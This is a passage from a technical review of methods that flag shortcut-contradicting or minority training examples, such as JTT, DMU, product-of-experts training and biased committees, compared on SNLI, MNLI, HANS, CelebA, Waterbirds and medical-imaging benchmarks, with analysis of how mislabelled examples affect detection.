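InterpoLL uses TinyBERT to flag examples for the larger BERT. Du and colleagues' version of JTT does the reverse, flagging a BERT teacher's errors and repeating them for a smaller student. Stacey and Rei tried both a teacher and a student as the detector for TinyBERT. The student worked much better for SNLI-hard, while the teacher worked slightly better for the full SNLI test set.

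### The comparison on SNLI-hard

The teacher is BERT throughout. The last column follows from the other two scores and the number of hard pairs, as before.

| Detector | Training targets | Full SNLI test set | SNLI-hard | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Labels | 78.25% | 56.98% | 88.8% |
| One teacher (JTT) | Labels | 76.25% | 55.93% | 86.3% |
| None | One teacher | 80.34% | 60.02% | 90.4% |
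| One teacher | One teacher | 80.80% | 60.88% | 90.7% |
| Teacher ensemble | One teacher | 80.78% | 61.15% | 90.5% |
| Teacher ensemble | Teacher ensemble | 80.98% | 61.64% | 90.6% |
| One student | One teacher | 80.25% | 65.94% | 87.4% |
| Eight students | One teacher | 80.88% | 66.42% | 88.1% |
| Eight students | Teacher ensemble | 81.01% | 66.48% | 88.2% |

The full variant of DMU beats JTT by 10.55 points on SNLI-hard. One can get from JTT to DMU in four steps:

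| Change | SNLI-hard | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, with a teacher as detector | 55.93% | |
| Distil from the teacher instead of training on labels | 60.88% | +4.95 |
| Flag the student's errors instead of the teacher's | 65.94% | +5.06 |
| Use eight students as detectors | 66.42% | +0.48 |
| Use eight teachers for the targets | 66.48% | +0.06 |

Distillation and the choice of detector contribute about five points each. The distillation step also includes longer training, since the student goes through the data up to ten more times.

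Without upsampling, distillation raises accuracy by only 3.04 points. Adding distillation to JTT produces a larger gain because upsampling the examples the teacher gets wrong lowers accuracy by 1.05 points when the student trains on labels, but raises it by 0.86 points when the student learns from the teacher. The 1.05-point loss is uncertain because the score for ordinary fine-tuning comes from a single run.

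Compared with plain distillation, upsampling the training examples that one teacher gets wrong leads to about 28 more correct answers on hard test pairs and 17 more on easy ones. Upsampling the examples that one student gets wrong leads to 193 more on hard pairs but 202 fewer on easy ones. The student is therefore the better detector only if more than about 40% of the pairs the model is used on are hard, compared with 33% in SNLI.

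### Why the teacher's errors help so little

A strong teacher makes fewer errors than a weak student, so upsampling its errors changes the training data less. BERT misclassifies 9% of the SNLI test pairs and TinyBERT 22%. BERT's error rate is probably lower on the training data, because it can memorise some of the labels. Stacey and Rei do not report how many pairs each detector flagged or make those numbers equal, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the amount of upsampling.

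By the earlier estimate, repeating TinyBERT's errors raises the share of hard pairs in the training data from 33% to 50%. The same calculation gives 45% for BERT's errors, or 38% if BERT flags only 3% of the training pairs with the same ratio of hard to easy. BERT's errors would then shift the mix between a quarter and two thirds as much as TinyBERT's, but they produce only 15% as much gain over plain distillation. The small number of flagged pairs probably explains part of this smaller gain, but not all of it. An ensemble of teachers also flags more pairs than one teacher, yet using an ensemble as the detector added only 0.27 points.

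Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison on MNLI between the bag-of-words detector, a BiLSTM (a small network that reads words in order), and BERT itself. BERT scored 62.9% on HANS before the second round of training, which used only the flagged pairs.

| Detector | Detector's accuracy on MNLI | Training pairs flagged | BERT's HANS score after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5% | 17,748 | 68.9% |
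| BiLSTM | 69.6% | 46,740 | 70.4% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 63,390 | 70.5% |

BERT flagged just over a quarter as many pairs as the bag-of-words model, but training on them produced almost four fifths as much gain, so a strong model's errors can be quite useful. However, the second round of training used only the flagged pairs, so flagging fewer pairs meant less training rather than a smaller change in the mix of examples.

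A strong model's errors may also be less useful because it has already learned many of the exceptions to the shortcuts, so wrong labels and truly difficult pairs would make up more of the errors that remain. The flagged sets fit this explanation. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Across MNLI, the average overlap is 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the rest. The order is reversed in the bag-of-words model's flagged set, at 0.26 for entailed pairs and 0.30 for the rest, while both averages are 0.26 in BERT's flagged set. The overlap shortcut therefore misleads more often in the weaker detector's set, which is also larger.

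Some of the examples a teacher misclassifies are still useful minority examples. In Du and colleagues' experiments, repeating the examples BERT misclassified raised MiniLM's HANS score by 4.3 points. MiniLM has 15 times as many parameters as TinyBERT, so it may be able to learn from examples that are too difficult for TinyBERT.

Using a single teacher as the detector causes another problem if the same teacher also supplies the targets. The teacher predicted the wrong label for every flagged pair, so each pair that DMU keeps trains the student to match probabilities that favor a wrong label, and six copies reinforce this. Flagging the student's own errors reduces this problem, because the teacher often labels those pairs correctly. Judging by the test error rates, BERT is right on more than half of the pairs that TinyBERT gets wrong.

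The ensemble results also fit this explanation. Accuracy on SNLI-hard is 60.88% with a single teacher. It rises to 61.15% with a teacher ensemble as the detector, which flags some pairs that the teacher supplying the targets gets right. It reaches 61.64% when the whole ensemble also supplies the targets, whose average can be right on a pair that one member got wrong. But this is still 4.8 points below the score with eight students as detectors and the same kind of targets, so poor targets are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

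Finally, the student's errors may be useful because they show what it has yet to learn. The result for TinyBERT fits that idea, but it could equally mean that any weak model would be a good detector. BERT gained slightly more on HANS from the errors of the two weaker models than from the set it flagged itself, so a model does not always learn most from its own errors.

### Deliberately weak detectors

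Several groups have trained weak models specifically to pick up shortcuts. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a TinyBERT with 4 million parameters as the weak model and BERT as the main one. They first trained TinyBERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, then froze it and trained BERT with a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label:

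$$p_{\text{combined}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{weak}}(y)\, p_{\text{main}}(y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{weak}}(k)\, p_{\text{main}}(k)}$$

The loss depends on the combined probabilities, but only BERT's parameters change. After training, BERT makes predictions alone.

This works like a gradual form of flagging. Suppose there are two labels and BERT gives each a probability of 0.5. If TinyBERT gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined probability is also 0.95, and the gradient on BERT's score for that label has a magnitude of 0.05. If TinyBERT gives the correct label only 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95, which is 19 times as large. BERT therefore learns mostly from examples that TinyBERT gets confidently wrong.

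Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident errors by hand. In 43%, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. So 86% fit one of the two best-known shortcuts. This share may not hold for TinyBERT's less confident errors, which DMU also flags.

The scores are averages over six runs. For the last row, Sanh and colleagues added BERT's ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3. MNLI-hard is made the same way as SNLI-hard.

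| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary training | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

TinyBERT follows the overlap shortcut almost perfectly. Using TinyBERT's errors to train BERT raised BERT's total HANS score from 62.4% to 68.8% but barely changed its accuracy on MNLI-hard. BERT also lost 17 points on the entailed pairs in HANS, so part of the gain comes from predicting entailment less often.

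Sanh and colleagues then replaced TinyBERT with larger weak models, up to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest one, BERT got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, below chance. A weak model of this size is confident and correct on most examples, so in a product of experts BERT receives almost no signal from them and learns mainly from the exceptions. Upsampling is safer because every example stays in the training data at least once, so a detector that is too strong mostly just reduces the gain from DMU.

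The experiments on SNLI help explain the large gain for TinyBERT. When Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with TinyBERT as the weak model, accuracy on SNLI-hard fell from 81.2% to 78.1% with the product of experts alone and rose to 82.0% with the ordinary loss added. The table puts that gain next to those from DMU:

| Source of the errors | Gain for TinyBERT on SNLI-hard | Gain for BERT on SNLI-hard |
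|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | +5.9 | +0.8 (Sanh and colleagues) |
| BERT | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The methods and teachers differ, so small differences between the cells mean little. But only pairing a weak detector with a weak student gave a large gain.

A model can also be weak because it was trained on little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a full-size BERT for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples and used it to weight the rest. They chose these settings so that the detector would make confident predictions but classify only 60–70% of the other training examples correctly.

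With a product of experts, this detector raised BERT's HANS score from 61.5% to 68.5% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. Sanh and colleagues got similar changes with TinyBERT. The number of parameters therefore matters only because it affects how much the detector learns. A model with a teacher's architecture can be a good detector if it trains on very little data.

Such detectors are also fairly consistent. Utama and colleagues trained ten with different random seeds and training samples. One failed to learn anything. The other nine scored 79–85% on MNLI pairs that a simple overlap model gets right and 56–59% on the rest. When the pairs were split by whether a hypothesis-only model gets them right, the ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%.

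*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) trains the weak and main models together. The loss on their combined prediction pushes them to learn different patterns, and a small additional loss on the weak model steers it toward the simple ones. With a bag-of-words weak model, BERT's score rose from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI-hard, while its MNLI accuracy fell by one point.

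They also found the same limit on how strong the weak model can be. Using two models of equal capacity gave poor results, often worse than ordinary training. Using BERT's third or sixth layer as the weak model didn't help either. For animal photographs, they built the weak model on the early layers of the main network. The weak model worked best when attached after the first block of layers, worked slightly less well after the second, and was harmful after the third.

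### Small models that choose data for larger ones

Recent work on large language models asks a related question, though usually without trying to find minority examples. *InstructDiff* (2026) selects training data by a measure of a model's uncertainty and tests whether small models can do this for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

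| Model that selects the data | Score of Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 |

The 0.5B and 1.5B models selected better data for the 7B model than random selection did, but the 7B model did best when it selected its own. This supports the idea that a model's own signals are the most informative. The 7B model is also the strongest of the three selectors, but strength alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the 0.5B model did better than the 1.5B model.

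Material that is hard for a student does not always help it, however. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two large models write solutions to the same mathematics problems. They then trained students on either the most likely or the least likely solution to each problem, according to the student's own probabilities before training. After one pass, the likely solutions worked better on almost every benchmark. After five passes, they still worked better in most tests of students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the unlikely solutions worked better on six of ten benchmarks for a 7B student and nine of ten for an 8B student.

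On the MATH benchmark, the 1.5B student scored 57.6% after training on likely solutions and 44.4% after training on unlikely ones, while the 8B student scored 92.0% and 93.0%. The 8B student's gain from unlikely solutions is small, and each score is the best of 20 checkpoints. The harm to the 1.5B student is much clearer. In one example, after training on unlikely solutions, it repeated the question and then got stuck on a wrong answer.

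TinyBERT is far smaller than any of these models, yet it benefited from examples it found hard. The tasks differ a lot, since NLI only requires choosing one of three labels, while these problems require a full solution. DMU also keeps all the easy examples in the training data, whereas Dang and colleagues replaced the likely solutions with unlikely ones.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

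One could test the explanations for TinyBERT's results by keeping the student, the source of the targets and the number of training steps fixed, except where a test concerns one of them. Four comparisons would be especially informative:

- **The number of errors.** Draw a random sample of the student's errors as large as the teacher's flagged set, and give both the same number of copies. If the student's advantage disappears, it came from flagging more examples.
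- **The quality of the targets.** Divide the student's errors into those that the teacher gets right and those that it gets wrong, then repeat equal numbers of each. If only the first group helps, try the second again with targets from a different teacher that gets those pairs right.
- **Noise and real difficulty.** Have several people relabel a sample from each flagged set. Repeating only the pairs whose labels they confirm would show whether the teacher's errors become useful once the wrong labels are gone.
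- **The student's own needs.** Use a second TinyBERT with a different random seed as the detector, and a BERT trained on 2,000 examples as another. If they work as well as the student itself at the same flagged-set size, the student needs a weak detector but not necessarily its own errors.

Each comparison should report accuracy on easy and hard pairs separately. TinyBERT is small enough that repeating all the comparisons with ten or more seeds would take little compute.

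## What do committees of models achieve on images, where the minority groups are known?

Stacey and Rei had to judge their detectors by the student model's final score. CelebA and Waterbirds include shortcut labels, so researchers can withhold them during training and then use them to count how many minority examples a detector found.

### A committee of small classifiers

*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained single detectors on CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group, with different learning rates and random seeds. It measured the share of blond men among each detector's errors. This share changed a lot with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points between seeds at the same learning rate. Detectors that differed only in their seed also disagreed about some of the blond men.

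Their own method replaces the single detector with a committee:

1. Train a network on the images without labels, so that it produces similar outputs for differently cropped and distorted versions of the same image. This is a form of *self-supervised* training. Then freeze the network.
2. Draw 30 or 40 small random subsets of the training data and train one committee member on each. A member consists of only two layers on top of the frozen network.
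3. After three to five passes, start training the main classifier on all the images. It also has two layers on top of the frozen network. Each image gets a weight that depends on how many members classify it correctly.
4. One pass later, start giving the members feedback. They now also learn to match the main classifier's predictions on images outside their own subsets.
5. Keep updating the main classifier and the committee in turn, and discard the committee at the end.

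The small subsets keep the members biased. On CelebA, each of the 40 members has a subset of 300 images. On average, a subset would contain about 42 blond women and two or three blond men, and about one subset in 13 would contain no blond men.

If c(x) is the share of members that classify image x correctly, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{c(x) + \alpha}$$

with α = 0.02. For a committee of 40, this gives:

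| Members that are right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 |
| 39 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 50 |

This vote-share rule raises an image's weight sharply only when nearly all members get it wrong. An image that half the members get wrong counts about twice as much as an easy one, and an image that they all get wrong counts 51 times as much. One error out of 40 raises the weight by only 2.5%, whereas DMU's any-error rule would give the image all its extra copies.

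To check where the weight goes, Kim and colleagues used a measure called enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{minority examples' share of the total weight}}{\text{minority examples' share of the training set}}$$

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so giving them 17% of the weight would be an enrichment of 20. The committee's enrichment was clearly higher than a single detector's, and blond men made up a much larger share of the images the committee flagged.

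The feedback changes the weights during training. Once the main classifier has learned a minority image, the committee members gradually learn the answer from the classifier, and the image's weight falls. Images the main classifier still gets wrong keep their high weights. Liu and colleagues had found that frequent re-flagging made JTT worse. The committee may avoid this problem because its members also keep training on their own small subsets, which keeps them biased.

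On CelebA, Kim and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% with a committee, compared with 81.1% for JTT and 47.2% for ordinary training. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 used for the other two scores, so network size does not explain the lead. But they tuned their settings on validation images that were all minority examples, so the method needs group labels for tuning, as JTT does. Han and colleagues later reported 88.9% with a single biased model instead of a committee, though in a different setup.

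### The committee's share of the gain

Kim and colleagues tested many combinations of the method's ideas on CelebA. All the models below use the frozen self-supervised network. The scores are worst-group accuracies with standard deviations over three runs.

| Detectors | Detectors' training data | Feedback | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 38.5% ± 4.1 |
| One, used as in JTT | All images | No | 57.7% ± 11.5 |
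| One | All images | No | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| One | Random subset | No | 72.7% ± 11.7 |
| One | Random subset | Yes | 77.9% ± 3.1 |
| 40 | All images | No | 78.0% ± 4.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | No | 81.3% ± 2.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | Yes | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

Going from one detector to 40 adds 13.9 points when they all train on the full data, 8.6 points with random subsets, and 7.6 points with random subsets and feedback. The smallest of these gains is still far larger than the half point DMU gained on SNLI-hard from seven extra detectors. The committee also makes the results more stable. With random subsets and no feedback, the standard deviation falls from 11.7 points to 2.3.

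However, the single detectors in this comparison are weak. JTT scores only 57.7% on the frozen features, compared with 81.1% when it trains a whole ResNet-50. The table therefore shows that a committee helps when the detectors are small layers on a frozen network, but it may help less when a single detector already works well.

The self-supervised features alone do not explain the gain on CelebA. Without the committee, they give 38.5%, less than ordinary training of a whole network. They do help when combined with the committee, since the full method scored 85.5%, compared with 80.8% without them.

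On the other datasets, the features account for nearly all of the gain. BAR contains photos of actions such as diving, where the place is the shortcut. NICO shows animals in different settings, and ImageNet-A contains photos that an ordinary ImageNet network gets wrong.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Self-supervised features | Features and committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 35.3% | 60.9% | 62.0% |
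| NICO | 42.6% | 52.2% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 34.2% | 36.0% |

On BAR and NICO, even the gain from the features may simply come from pretraining on ImageNet. These datasets are small, so Kim and colleagues started their self-supervised training there from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Another team got 70.6% on a similar version of BAR with ordinary training from a pretrained network. CelebA is therefore the only dataset that supports a large benefit from the committee.

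### Voting minority examples out

That other team used an ensemble for a different purpose. Their starting point was Learning from Failure, which weights examples by the loss of a biased model trained next to the main one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that the biased model is not biased enough. Its training data include the minority examples, so it slowly learns them, and their weights fall. The ensemble's job is to remove these examples from the biased model's training data:

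1. Train five detectors with the biased loss from Learning from Failure, for only 1,000 steps each.
2. Let each detector flag the images whose true label it gives a probability below 0.99.
3. Remove the images that at least three detectors flag, and train the biased model on the rest.
4. Train the main model on all the images, with weights from the biased model as before.

The detectors add only 5,000 steps to a training run of 50,000.

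The detectors pick up different parts of the same shortcut. In BFFHQ, a dataset of face photos, the task is to tell young people from old, and 99% of the 19,200 training images show either a young woman or an old man. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a face each detector relied on. One detector's highlighted area covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows, while another's covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows.

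Lee and colleagues report how many images of each kind remained, which is enough to calculate the precision of three rules on BFFHQ. The last column gives the main model's accuracy on test images that go against the shortcut. This accuracy is 69.2% when no images are removed.

| Remove an image if | Minority images removed | Majority images removed | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector flags it | 76% | 15% | 5% | 71.5% |
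| At least 3 of 5 detectors flag it | 76% | 8% | 9% | 75.1% |
| At least 1 of 5 detectors flags it | 98% | 43% | 2% | 70.0% |

The paper describes the last rule as removing only images that all five detectors flag, but the counts fit only the rule given here.

The majority vote finds as many minority images as a single detector does and wrongly removes half as many majority images. The any-error rule finds nearly all the minority images, but it also removes so many majority images that the biased model learns the shortcut less well.

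A precision of 9% would be a serious problem for upsampling, because 91% of the extra copies would be of majority examples. It does much less harm here, because the biased model still has more than 17,000 majority images to learn from.

The next table compares removal with averaging the predictions of five biased models. Minority examples make up 1% of each of the four training sets. The shortcut is the digit's color in the first dataset and the animal's color in the third.

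| Method | Colored digits | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 76.8% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| Average of five biased models | 66.7% | 69.1% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Removal with one detector | 79.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 71.6% |
| Removal by majority vote of five | 81.2% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 73.4% |

Averaging barely helps on three datasets and loses ten points on the colored digits. All five models still train on the minority examples and eventually learn them, so the average has the same weakness as each model. Removal by vote does better on every dataset and is more stable than removal by a single detector. On dogs and cats, the standard deviation over five runs is 1.1 points with five detectors and 6.6 with one.

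The absolute scores are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy each run reached at any point in training. Someone without a labeled test set would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

### A biased council for medical images

Shortcuts are a practical problem in medical imaging. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that relies on the drain will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

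Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, train between 2 and 128 output layers on top of one shared network, each on its own random subset and with the biased loss. The main model learns to agree with this council where it is right and to disagree where it is wrong. Let p be the average probability that the council gives to the true label, and p̃ the probability from the main model. The loss is

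$$L = -\,p \log \tilde{p} \;-\; \lambda\,(1-p)\log\big(\tilde{p}(1-p) + p(1-\tilde{p})\big)$$

If the council is right and confident, p is close to 1 and the first term, which is the ordinary loss, dominates. If the council is wrong and confident, the second term dominates and pushes the main model towards the opposite answer, which is correct because there are only two labels.

Luo and colleagues designed this loss partly in response to weighting schemes such as Kim and colleagues'. They argue that too much weight on minority examples can teach a model the reverse shortcut, for example that a drain means a healthy lung. The first term is meant to prevent this by keeping the majority examples useful. But they set λ to 100 and 300 in two of their seven test scenarios, so their method can also emphasise minority examples very strongly.

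They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Averaged over the seven scenarios, the AUC was 80.4% for their method, 76.1% for JTT and 73.8% for ordinary training.

Almost 90% of the improvement over ordinary training comes from three versions of one dataset, in which most pneumonia cases come from one X-ray collection and most healthy cases from another. In the most extreme version, where 99% of training images fit this pattern, the AUC rose from 59.2% to 78.0%. In the other four scenarios, which involve gender, chest drains and age, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +2.5 points. The large gains therefore come from a strong shortcut that the researchers created by combining the two collections.

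The results do not clearly show how much the council adds. Using more output layers generally helped in the two scenarios where Luo and colleagues varied the number, but the number they chose differed widely between scenarios. They also did not compare their method with the committee of Kim and colleagues.

### Flagging images without a committee

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds minority images using a fully trained model, which makes too few errors on its training data for JTT to work. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. The idea is that the model classifies majority images by a general rule but has memorised the minority images individually, so its predictions on minority images are more likely to change.

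On Waterbirds, blurring flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images (70% recall, 37% precision). By the figures given earlier, JTT's detector has lower recall, about 50%, but higher precision, 46%. JTT's detector also finds 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the smallest group, while blurring finds 39. Kumar then retrained the model, sampling flagged and unflagged images equally within each class. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups.

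This evidence comes from a single run on one dataset, and there may be a simpler explanation. Blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colors of the background. The model may classify a blurred waterbird on land as a landbird because only the background remains. If so, the method would work for coarse shortcuts such as backgrounds but fail for shortcuts in fine detail.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, start from a model's average loss on an image during training, which indicates how much the model has to memorise that image. They show that such scores mostly reflect the shortcut, so a common bird can look difficult only because of its background. They therefore train a first model that concentrates on easy images and learns the shortcut, then a second model that has to learn what the first one misses.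 The first model's score for each image helps find minority images, and the second model's score helps choose among the majority images.

An ordinary model trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data. But a random 10% with equal numbers from each true group reached 92.7%. On this dataset, getting the group proportions right is enough, as Liu and colleagues also found with JTT. The scores were more useful on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos taken indoors and outdoors. Training on the selected images gave 79.4%, compared with 70.1% for the group-balanced random sample.

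*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents *NSF*, a method that flags an image if its features in the trained model are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. It then rescales the features to reduce the differences between flagged and unflagged images, and retrains the last layer.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose the label y and the shortcut a are each 1 or −1, the features are (Ba, y), and a share ρ of the examples has a = y. B is the strength of the shortcut relative to the real feature. The average of the class y = 1 is then ((2ρ − 1)B, 1), and the average of the other class is the same point with both signs reversed. A minority example of the first class lies at (−B, 1), which is closer to the wrong average if

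$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

B must be larger than 1.05 if 95% of examples fit the shortcut, and larger than 1.41 if only 75% do. NSF therefore misses shortcuts that are weak or that many examples contradict, and Li and colleagues name weaker biases as a limitation. When B is large enough, NSF is effective and fast. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% with a few seconds of extra training.

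The same group returned to committees in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, *CHORD*, also applies the distance rule in the feature spaces of several other pretrained networks. These networks were trained on different data or with different objectives, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had found to produce more varied errors than different random seeds. CHORD keeps a proposed image only if it also lies on the wrong side in the model that needs correcting and moves back to its own class once the difference between the two sides is reduced. It generally gives more weight to images that several networks support.

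On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the model's own features alone and 89.1% with six additional networks. Adding any one of the six gave between 86.3% and 87.8%, so one network provides much of the benefit. Replacing the six networks' splits with random ones lowered the score to 75.3%, so the choice of images matters too. CHORD can't recover a real feature that the original model never learned, and suitable pretrained networks may not exist for specialised kinds of images.

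### Benchmarks that disagree

Each cell in this table shows worst-group accuracy with ordinary training and then with the method, as reported in the method's own paper:

| Method | How it flags images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Errors of one early model | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Errors of 40 small classifiers | | 47.2% → 85.5% |
| Kumar | Changes after blurring | 57.3% → 80.8% | |
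| Fazla and Hashemi | Average loss in two models | 81.2% → 91.9% | |
| NSF | Distance in one feature space | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% |
| CHORD | Distance in several feature spaces | 72.6% → 93.1% | 47.2% → 89.1% |

The baseline scores on Waterbirds differ by 24 points, more than the final scores do, partly because Fazla and Hashemi balance the classes in their baseline. The methods also use different data. CHORD flags and retrains on the validation images, without their group labels, and NSF uses these images too. About 11% of the Waterbirds validation images show waterbirds on land, compared with 1% of the training images, so both methods have an easier task there than JTT. A difference of a few points between two rows is therefore weak evidence that one way of flagging is better.

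Even a fair comparison on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++. That method retrains only the last layer. NSF and CHORD also freeze the main network, and neither paper tests its method on NICO++.

To explain such reversals, Bell and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on smaller groups, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

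$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for CheXpert, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A negative K means that reweighting the groups worsens predictions for the worst group, so the shortcut is not the main difficulty. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose committee made a large difference on CelebA and almost none on NICO, the predecessor of NICO++. CelebA, where committees have their best results, is an unusually favorable test for them. Bell and colleagues also object to using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels come from outside annotators and could reinforce harmful views.

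One proposal for a new dataset is to calculate K and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. Compared with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy on six of eight datasets, by up to 2.2 points, and lowered it on the other two, by up to 3.6 points. Calculating K requires group labels, which the methods in this section are meant to work without.

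## How many of the flagged examples are simply mislabelled?

Nobody knows which SNLI pairs are minority examples, so someone has to read the flagged pairs to find out what a detector has found. Stacey and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini, a large language model. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then used several methods to select pairs from another 10,000. For each method, they read 50 of the selected pairs, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and checked the labels:

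| Pairs | Wrong labels | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI training data | 4% | 3.84 |
| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini rated as most difficult | 16% | 4.44 |
| Pairs with the most uncertain predictions | 24% | 5.26 |
| Misclassified pairs | 54% | 5.92 |

A single author judged that 54% of the misclassified pairs had a wrong label, and the paper warns that NLI labels can be highly subjective. With only 50 pairs per method, the 54% could plausibly be anything from 40% to 67%, and the 24% anything from 14% to 37%.

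The figures are consistent. GPT-4o-mini misclassifies about 7.5% of SNLI test pairs. If its error rate is the same on the training pairs and 54% of those errors are due to wrong labels, then about 4% of all pairs are mislabeled, which matches the first row. Its predictions therefore seem to differ from nearly all the wrong labels, and wrong labels account for about half of its errors because it makes few real mistakes.

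The mislabeled share of flagged examples should be smaller with a weaker detector. If 4% of pairs are mislabeled and every detector disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels, then given the models' test error rates, mislabeled pairs would make up 48% of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 38% of BERT's and 17% of TinyBERT's. The 54% figure therefore probably doesn't apply to DMU with a TinyBERT student.

### Why a wrong label looks like a minority example

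An error-based detector compares its prediction with the given label. The two can differ because the shortcut leads to a wrong prediction on a correctly labeled minority example, or because the example is mislabeled, in which case the prediction is usually right. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00 in both cases. Error counts, average losses and weights such as DPR's all depend on the probability of the given label, so they can't separate minority examples from mislabeled ones.

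Suppose a model finds the true label of an NLI pair with probability a, and otherwise picks one of the other two labels at random. If the given label is a random wrong one, the model disagrees with it with probability

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

This is 90% for a model with 80% accuracy, and it rises as the model improves, unless the model has memorised the wrong label.

Even if each image's background is known, wrong labels put images in the wrong groups, because Waterbirds defines its groups by both label and background. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land become "waterbirds on land". That was originally the smallest group, with 56 images, and only about 50 of them keep their label, so 87% of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would be landbirds. When Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Optimal Transport Reweighting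 for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, which relies on these groups, fell from 90.6% to 72.9%.

### What voting does to wrong labels

The earlier example of eight models with independent errors had no mislabeled examples. Suppose 2% of the training examples are mislabeled and each model misclassifies 90% of these. Minority examples still make up 10% of the data, with an error rate of 40%, and the other 88% have an error rate of 5%.

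One model then flags 10.2% of the training set, made up of misclassified minority examples (4.0% of the training set), mislabeled examples (1.8%) and ordinary examples (4.4%). Mislabeled examples are therefore 1.8/10.2, or 18%, of the flagged set. The last column below shows their share of the next training set if it contains six copies of each flagged example.

| Flag an example if | Share of data flagged | Minority | Mislabeled | Ordinary | Mislabeled share of next training set |
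|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only model errs | 10% | 39% | 18% | 43% | 7% |
| At least 1 of 8 errs | 41% | 24% | 5% | 71% | 4% |
| At least 2 of 8 err | 16% | 56% | 13% | 32% | 7% |
| At least 3 of 8 err | 9% | 73% | 21% | 5% | 8% |
| At least 5 of 8 err | 4% | 47% | 53% | under 0.1% | 10% |
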